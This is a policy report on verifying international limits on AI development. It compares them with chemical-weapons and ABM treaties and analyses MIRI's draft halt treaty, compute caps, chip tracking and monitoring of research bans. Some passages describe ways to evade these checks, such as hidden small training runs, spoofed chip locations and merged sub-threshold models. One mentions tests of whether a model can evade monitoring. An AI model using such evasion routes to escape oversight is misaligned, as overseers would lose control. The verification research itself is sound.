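An inspector with full access to a factory can see its trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, in which the inspected state negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see and how. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present.

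Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when something is hidden from inspectors, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is harmless. If a company has covered a reactor to protect a new process for making pesticide, for example, the state might lift part of the cover or let the inspectors look in from the doorway to show that the reactor is not producing a weapon. Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job.

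Routine visits cover only declared plants, but a member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other state cannot refuse. The OPCW gives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of receiving the request. The inspected state may still use managed access, and may take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let the inspectors into the site. Meanwhile, they can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave.

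*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of security agreements and their lessons for AI, says the authority to conduct these inspections is crucial to the convention's effectiveness. That is hard to establish because no state is known to have requested one. The United States accused Iran of breaking the convention but never asked for an inspection. The authority to inspect may deter cheating, but governments also seem reluctant to make a public accusation that inspectors might fail to confirm.

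### What the chemical industry wanted

Chemical companies took part in the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their representatives met governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and some companies opened their plants for trial inspections while diplomats were still drafting the text. The companies wanted predictable inspections and protection for their trade secrets, and the final text includes both. In 1997 the main American industry association urged the Senate to approve the convention.

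The companies had commercial reasons for this. Three years after the convention took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so American manufacturers would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. The companies also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, which Iraq had used in the 1980s with the help of foreign suppliers.

### The record of destruction and the failures

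In 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, 72,304 tonnes in all, according to the Russian news site The Insider. Uzumcu (2024), who ran the organisation for eight years, recalls that the final deadline was 2012 and that the convention gave no legal basis for extending it. After sometimes fierce debates, the members let the countries with the largest stockpiles continue destroying them under extra transparency measures. This was a sensible way to handle a breach by parties that were still trying to comply.

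Syria was a much harder case. It joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. An international operation removed these from the country and destroyed them. But Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* explains that the declaration had left out facilities, materials and munitions. Investigators later found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021.

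Inspectors made real progress only after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs. Syria has since regained its rights, but 19 of the 26 questions about its original declaration remain open. It is far easier for inspectors to confirm that a country has destroyed what it declared than that it declared everything.

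The convention is weaker still against a powerful member. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* repeats Britain's accusations that Russia used a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018 and has used riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Members can refer grave breaches to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia has also used a council meeting to dispute the findings against Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

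The OPCW is also short of money. Members still owed about a quarter of its 2026 budget in late November, and its director-general told staff to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

### How well the comparison with AI holds

Both treaties limited things that can be counted, such as launchers or tonnes of a chemical. The closest equivalents for AI are advanced chips and the FLOP used in training. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concentrates on rules for training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips, because checking compliance looks relatively tractable. But a tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1993, whereas better training methods let a developer build a more capable model with the same FLOP. A numerical limit on AI would therefore have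 to fall over time to keep the same effect.

Much less of AI development is visible from outside. Satellites could show where the Krasnoyarsk radar was and which way it faced. That gave the United States good reason to suspect a breach, although it did not settle the radar's purpose. Satellites can also photograph a large data centre, but the building looks the same whether its computers are training Alder, the imaginary American model, or serving it to hospitals. This makes a data centre more like a chemical plant than a radar, and checking it would probably require going inside or seeing its records.

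Managed access would be harder to arrange there. A chemical test can show whether sarin is present without revealing anything else about the factory, but no comparably simple test shows what a training run is for. An inspector who had to study Alder's code might learn the developer's most valuable methods. The delay before a challenge inspection would also matter more, because an operator can delete a file in seconds, while chemical traces are hard to remove completely.

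The difference in speed is probably the most serious. The United States waited about seven years for the Soviet Union to start demolishing a radar, but developers now release new frontier systems within months of one another. Even the six months' notice in the ABM Treaty could be long enough for a departing country to train a new model. The convention's simplified procedure for changing its schedules can take about a year when nobody objects. Its members added the Novichok agents only after the attack in England, although these were already illegal as weapons because the convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. An AI agreement could also combine a broad ban with a list that experts update. But the broad ban would be difficult to write because the same copy of Alder can repair one network while attacking another, so its developer's purpose is a poor guide to whether the ban should apply.

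Companies also had to give up very little revenue under the two treaties. Nationwide missile defences had no consumer market, and the convention still let manufacturers sell thousands of tonnes of phosgene for plastics. Chemical companies accepted inspections to protect a profitable business from association with chemical weapons, which they hardly sold. AI developers would have similar reasons to accept a ban on models built to design chemical weapons, but a slowdown in training would hold back the product that their customers pay for.

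## A draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft agreement under which AI developers would give up their next generation of products. MIRI is an American non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. The draft is the fullest text so far of a mutual limit on AI development.

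Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability, not what the US government calls "super intelligence". The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each member would promise not to build one and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows how close a given project is to superintelligence, members would also have to prevent work that materially advances towards it. Its drafters think the halt might have to last for decades.

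### Who would decide

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body below it would set detailed rules, track chips and monitor training. Either government could veto the body's actions. Other countries could join the treaty and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote on amendments.

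An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its council has 15 members, ten of them elected, and makes most decisions by majority vote. The newer version should be easier for the United States and China to accept but harder for other countries, because those two governments could rewrite rules that a country such as Brazil had agreed to.

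### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The member reports it in advance, with the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing; only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

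The treaty's upper limit on training compute, 10^24 FLOP, is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the level at which Californian law defines a frontier model. A training run at the limit would cost about $1 million. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would prohibit a training run of that size.

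According to MIRI, the limit is so low because a developer can only measure a model's abilities after training it, and nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to produce a superintelligence. Training methods also improve. By one estimate, the FLOP needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, so after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 9 × 10^24 achieves now.

The rule for medium-sized training runs is an unusually strong mutual limit. A Chinese inspector could stop a company in Ohio from training a modest model, and an American inspector could do the same in Shanghai. The Technical Body could make exceptions, even for runs above the upper limit, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

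### Chips and research

Members would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how the owners use them. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so anyone using a small, unmonitored group of chips would struggle to complete a prohibited run. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

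If research continued and training efficiency kept tripling each year, a single H100 could do the work of the original 16 within three years. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which would be undesirable and perhaps impossible, according to the paper.

The draft therefore restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would decide what members must monitor and what they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to enforce, because a technique for training a drug-discovery model on less data might also work for a chatbot.

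Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, so they think governments could keep track of many of them. An American ban on publishing could still fail in court. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a ban violates the First Amendment.

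### What today's developers could still do

If the agreement took effect while Alder was on sale, its developer could keep providing Alder to hospitals, improve it slightly with further training and build specialised tools. But the developer would have to abandon Alder's successor, close the teams working on better training methods and admit inspectors to its data centres. If the US government took or moved the developer's chips, the developer might be entitled to compensation.

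The draft treaty would leave existing models in use and only limit how much anyone could train them further. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them.

This part of the draft is out of date because it relies on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. According to the draft, once a model could automate a substantial part of that research, a halt would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would need more intrusive monitoring. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Writing code is only part of research, but a government adopting the text now would probably need strict rules on what existing models may do.

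Developers would not be parties to the agreement. If Alder's developer secretly trained a model above the limit, an American agency would punish it under American law, with penalties severe enough to deter others. The United States would answer to China for failing to prevent the breach. It would have 36 hours to acknowledge a Chinese complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order closer monitoring, make the United States give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

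But the council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any finding against itself and any short-notice inspection on its own territory. This reverses the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the council has to vote to stop an inspection, and it protects the two countries most able to build a superintelligence. If either cheated, the other would have to rely on its own spies and respond on its own.

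### Measures against violators and outsiders

Any member with credible evidence of a prohibited project could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against it, wherever it was. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It would have to explain its actions publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. It could not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

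The legal threshold for these measures is low. The draft presumes that any unauthorised project that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. That presumption would cover a country that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a medical model without permission. An air strike on a project costing a couple of million dollars should fail the draft's requirement that force be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking country would be the first to judge whether the strike met it.

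Countries that stayed out of the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from these countries. The research rules would apply to members' citizens abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue prohibited work would risk arrest. Members could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and poorer members would get help with the costs.

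MIRI gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond when countries pursue dangerous technology. Neither example is very encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, and years of sabotage against Iran were followed by air strikes. AI chips may be easier to withhold than nuclear technology, however, because a handful of companies control the supply, and a country with no chips could not train a large model.

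### How a halt would end

The draft has no end date. Its authors suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research had succeeded for years and experts agreed that its methods worked, but the articles contain no such test. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines what the test might be. None of the arms control and environmental treaties it studies, including the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement, specifies a goal that would end the treaty once met. They mainly set rules for members that want to leave early.

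Finke distinguishes relaxing an agreement from terminating it. Members relax a training limit by raising it, for example from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and they remain bound by the new figure. They terminate the agreement by removing the limit for good. Finke expects a series of gradual increases and judges the possible conditions for them by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy.** Members can meet the condition only if the danger has really fallen, even though companies will spend heavily on meeting it by any means.
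2. **Preservation of sovereignty.** A state that changes its mind about the risk has a plausible way out.
3. **Verifiability.** All members can tell whether they have met the condition.
4. **Precedent.** Similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
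| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations reach a set standard | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Every condition for ending the halt has a drawback. A five-year limit is easy to verify, but the passage of time does not make AI safer. A standard for safety research would measure the right thing, but nobody yet knows how to write one. If the condition depended on the number of incidents, someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause one deliberately.

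Finke therefore recommends imposing the limit at once for five years and creating a new organisation to write the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members must accept them. If the members cannot agree by the end of the five years, they can extend the agreement for two more or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and left binding measures for later. But Finke would apply the restrictions from the beginning because AI changes much faster than the atmosphere.

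In MIRI's draft, either the United States or China can veto a higher limit, so deadlock favours the more cautious government. Finke's plan requires agreement for an extension, which gives the advantage to the government more eager to resume.

Finke would also let a state withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement had acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and began building a data centre, a member that gave notice then would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

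MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time the state must hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. These terms would prevent a quick return to racing if the state obeyed, but a government that leaves because it fears falling behind is unlikely to give up its chips first. States would be more likely to respect Finke's clause, although the halt could then collapse at four months' notice.

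### Does the danger justify a halt?

Scher and colleagues rely partly on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, and conclude that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

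These figures are informed guesses, whereas nuclear engineers can test many of the parts that might fail. The figures also do not measure how much a halt would reduce the danger. If a halt collapsed after ten years, development might resume with cheaper chips and more countries able to compete.

Slowing development could also remove some of the danger, with fewer drawbacks than stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others proposed taking "maybe a decade or so" to reach superintelligence, rather than a single year. Kokotajlo and Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

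Much of the disagreement is about whether more capable models would help researchers solve alignment. People who favour a controlled slowdown argue that better models make better research assistants and more realistic test subjects, and that a research ban would hold up safety work too. Scher and colleagues reply that a model capable of solving alignment may already be too dangerous to trust, and that developers cannot reliably predict which training run will produce one. This is a strong argument for stopping early, but it gives less support for stopping for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough.

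### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

According to the paper proposing the treaty, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Since then, President Trump has rejected even a slowdown, and Chinese officials have been suspicious of American proposals for one. The paper also acknowledges that the treaty would make the United States give up its lead.

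MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a near miss, and describes a gradual route. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure channels and tell each other about major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The warning channel planned in September 2026 fits the second step, but the governments have not announced the promise or any exchange of notices about training.

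*A Narrow Path*, a related plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries build lasting international institutions and a science of safe AI. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for large models. National regulators, independent of politicians, could stop a training run or dissolve a company.

ControlAI and Apart Research, a research group, invited people to red-team the plan, meaning to look for ways it could fail. The exercise raised several problems with applying it in China:

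- Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, so they cannot be independent in the way the plan assumes.
- Local officials want investment and may protect a favoured developer. During a campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.
- A developer could train several models below the licensing threshold and merge them into a more capable one.
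- China may lose interest in the agreement once it can make enough advanced chips for itself.

China's civil nuclear industry suggests an answer to the first two. International inspectors operate there alongside Chinese agencies that are not independent, and the arrangement works reasonably well. MIRI's draft has a similar advantage, because American inspectors would visit Chinese data centres rather than depend on a provincial governor's reports. The United States needs outside inspection too, because in 2026 American officials reportedly told their own model-testing unit to stop publishing its assessments.

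While China needs foreign chips, access to them gives it a reason to stay in the agreement. Outside inspectors cannot replace that incentive once China can make its own chips, and MIRI's draft then relies more heavily on monitoring Chinese factories and on the threat of force.

### Could enforcement start a war?

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat. The comparison works best when the violator is a third country. If China found a secret American project, however, it would have to threaten its main ally, which has nuclear weapons.

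Scher and colleagues argue that states that fear superintelligence might attack each other's projects even without a treaty. A treaty would at least provide inspections, a way to settle disputes and a list of milder measures to try before attacking. Governments would also know in advance what could provoke an attack.

The promise not to retaliate would restrain members somewhat, but it would not bind a country that never joined. The draft's precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how Russia would respond if it stayed outside the treaty and someone bombed one of its data centres.

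The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and many states reject a broad right to strike first. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto that.

### Who would restrain the enforcers?

The agreement would let governments track AI researchers, monitor their employment and forbid them to publish. Scher and colleagues also suggest that members consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They admit that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present race is more dangerous to freedom because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

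That comparison applies only if the first superintelligence obeys its owners, which the authors consider unlikely. If it disobeys, the authors' case for the halt rests on the danger of extinction, and the risk of tyranny under the agreement still counts against the halt.

The draft bans retaliation against whistleblowers, requires members to offer them asylum and makes the Executive Council review every Protective Action. But the review would be weak in the cases that matter most, because only the United States and China would sit on the council at first. If American aircraft destroyed an Indian data centre by mistake, the United States could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. The 15-member council in the earlier version could outvote the attacker, but the United States and China would have less reason to sign that version.

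## How compliance with limits on AI development could be checked

Satellites cannot show what a data centre's computers are working on, so a government that accepted a limit on AI training would need other ways to check whether its rival was complying. It would have to find out where the rival's AI chips were, what they were computing, and whether anyone was doing forbidden research elsewhere.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied the first two problems for RAND, an American research organisation. In their scheme, each country declares its large groups of AI chips and the work it does on them. The verifier then has four things to confirm:

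1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. That work obeyed the rules. For example, a model passed the required safety tests.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. The country has no large group of undeclared chips.

A country that meant to cheat would look for whatever the verifier was worst at confirming, so perfect records of declared data centres would be of little use if nobody was looking for hidden ones.

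### The size of a forbidden run

MIRI's draft treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. A modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so a single chip would need 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 29,000 days, to reach the cap. A thousand chips sharing the work would need about 29 days.

A thousand Nvidia H100 chips cost about $30 million, which many governments and companies could afford. The 16 chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored would take almost five years at this rate. (The two years in MIRI's own estimate assume that the chips run at full theoretical speed, which is rare in practice.)

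A low cap is harder to check than a high one because smaller runs are easier to hide. A developer with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run at the cap would use 29,000 of them, less than a thousandth. If the developer's records left just 1 per cent of its chip-days unexplained, it could have completed twelve such runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 8 per cent of the year's capacity and be much harder to hide.

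### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that any violator will be a sophisticated, well-funded government. It could spread a training run across many modest data centres, so a search for huge buildings might miss the run. Scher and Thiergart would instead track AI chips, because only a few companies can make them.

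The simplest method is to have inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately, but the host country would have to let the inspectors in. A less intrusive method is to have each chip answer signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from each server. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think that chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

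Chips already sold are a problem for both methods. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors failed to trace one in a thousand of those, whoever had the missing chips could reach the cap in two to three weeks. Export controls make tracing chips somewhat easier because they keep most of them in fewer countries.

### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

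Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Each could in principle confirm all four points by itself, given enough supporting measures, so a verifier using several would be protected if one failed.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the code and data behind each model. Confidential computing lets a verifier test a secret model and receive only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. Chips that need a regularly renewed certificate to keep working, like those in Haydn Belfield's plan, could deal with hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

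Security features built into AI chips would give a verifier more information than any other kind of check, but they are also the hardest to trust. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features in leading companies' hardware. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The United States and China would also each have to worry about chips that the other had designed or made.

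The second and third layers use separate attached devices and do not change the AI chips themselves. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and the verifier checks whether this traffic fits the declared work. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Taps placed further from the chips are easier to install but miss more of the traffic.

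The third layer consists of sensors that measure things like the chips' power use. Suppose Alder's developer declares that it spent the year serving Alder to hospitals and training one small model. The verifier reruns random pieces of the declared training on a separate computer that both sides trust, to see whether they produce the declared results. It then compares the total computing required for all the declared work with the amount indicated by the power readings. If the readings indicate much more, that suggests the developer left out a job, but a run of 10^24 FLOP could easily fall within the margin of error.

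Taps and sensors could also contain hidden spying equipment. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, public design, scan the finished devices and take apart a random few.

Scher and Thiergart suggest another physical check, which needs no access to anyone's code. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. One group would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so if the cap were that low, the check would only delay a run that broke it. The same group would need 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

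The last three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They depend on people, and work best when many people would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. In a formal whistleblower programme, employees could see what their employer had declared about their work and privately tell an inspector if it was false. A small, carefully chosen team is more likely to keep quiet, and AI is making small teams more productive.

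| Layer | What the other side could learn | Readiness in July 2025 | What another layer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Only test results if the features work; possibly weights and code if they fail | Early versions exist but are probably too easy to break | Evidence that nobody has tampered with the chips |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips, for analysis on trusted computers | The strongest taps and the methods of analysis do not exist yet | A search for hidden data centres |
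| Sensors | Patterns of power use; the reruns also require code and data | Needs new devices, trusted computers and better methods | A way to detect small jobs |
| Whistleblowers | What employees disclose, ideally only violations | Could start soon, with uncertain results | Evidence about small, loyal teams |
| Interviews | Answers to agreed questions, perhaps with some trade secrets | Could start soon, with uncertain results | Records that expose a rehearsed lie |
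| Intelligence agencies | Whatever the spies can find | Already at work | Evidence that other countries can check |

Baker and colleagues consulted 18 specialists and found a plausible defence against every kind of evasion they considered, but many of these defences have yet to be built or tested against skilled attackers. Scher and Thiergart similarly judged that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. They were more hopeful about agreements that allow physical inspections, because direct access can often make up for missing technology.

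### Why a fixed cap loses force

Even if every check worked, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit more capable models each year as training methods improved. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores for 179 models into a single scale of capability, then related each model's capability to the FLOP that its developer used to train it:

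capability = k × log(FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at about 0.168 and found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The FLOP needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed today to match a run at the 10^24 cap | FLOP needed to match today's run at the cap | Chips needed to do that in 29 days |
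|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 167 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 28 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 5 |

After three years, a developer could obey the cap and still train a model that would take more than 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the cap were lowered in line with the third column to prevent this, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

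The factor of six is very uncertain. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the yearly improvement could plausibly be anywhere from none to fiftyfold. MIRI's draft assumes a factor of three. The last row of the table probably also exaggerates what five chips could do. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones.

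### What Anthropic's disclosure means for thresholds

It is no longer safe to assume that the leading language models are consistently those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on those grounds in 2024. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

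The largest Claude models may still have used more compute. But in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures include the later stages of training, and calls them bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The arithmetic supports this, since a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 29 days on 10,000 chips, or less than ten months on 1,000. Baker and colleagues suggested that monitoring might start at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier training was approaching that scale in early 2025, but that threshold now looks much too high.

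Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He thinks the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic has proposed since June could affect his company more than most, because he believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. But he cannot be sure, since developers usually keep their training compute figures secret. A regulator that relied on what companies reported would have the same difficulty.

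One alternative is to limit a more direct measure of what training has achieved. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that its developer held back from training. Developers would agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they could monitor their models well enough, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

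Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that a limit on prediction error leaves out reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same prediction error, 0.904 and 0.902 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale, but they score 127 and 149 on a broad capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower error, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on prediction error would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

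Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could manipulate the perplexity measure, although they think a limit based on it would be better than nothing. Kaplan prefers a combination of checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

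These checks track the danger better than counting computing operations does, but most of them require access to the model. A company that already admits evaluators can provide that access fairly easily. Two rival governments would need a way to test each other's models without seeing the weights, and to confirm that the tested model was the one in use.

### Checking a ban on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

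Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek would be watched closely, as would researchers whose lawful work resembled banned work. Scher's best estimate is that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If the ban also covered better AI chips, inspectors would watch the companies that make chip-design software and the few factories that can produce advanced chips.

| Target | Main methods | Cost to privacy and scientific freedom |
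|---|---|---|
| AI developers | AI review of all code, resident inspectors, monitoring software on work computers | Constant surveillance at work; possible leaks of trade secrets |
| Researchers doing related lawful work | Registration of plans, review before publication, interviews | Delays to harmless research, or its suppression |
| Users of declared chips | Software that scans questions and answers for forbidden research | Scanning of private material from people who do no AI research |
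| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | Searches of innocent people; powers that a government could turn on its critics |

Small experiments would be the hardest to find. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. At the rate in the earlier example, eight chips could do that much computation in less than four days. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips this small.

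Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting larger experiments. An idea that works in a small test often fails in a big one, so anyone trying to advance the frontier eventually needs a lot of computing power. Inspectors would monitor the biggest data centres and could check each training run there for important new methods. A secret team could still discover a new method, but would find it much harder to use.

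Scher guesses that making the research a crime would reduce it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. He considers secret data centres the most serious gap, especially once AI can do most of the research. A hidden project would then need chips but hardly any scientists, so few people could report it.

The checks would intrude on the privacy of many people outside AI companies. If a doctor asked Alder about a patient, software would have to scan the question in case it was part of a forbidden research project. Scher would let software do nearly all the checking and show only suspicious cases to people. This is less intrusive than having inspectors read everything, but a government could use the same system to look for dissidents. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and thinks whistleblower programmes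 carry much less of these risks.

Lie detection shows how difficult the balance is. Scher includes research into better lie detectors among his 28 methods, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because the technology would be so easy to abuse. Their caution seems right, since a reliable lie detector would be useful to every police state, even after the AI agreement had ended.

Reviewing research before publication would affect science more directly. Computer scientists often share code publicly while they are still working on it, and those in restricted fields would have to stop doing so. Reviewers would also find it hard to predict what research will lead to, so a cautious one might block a good deal of harmless work.

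### Which limits could be checked

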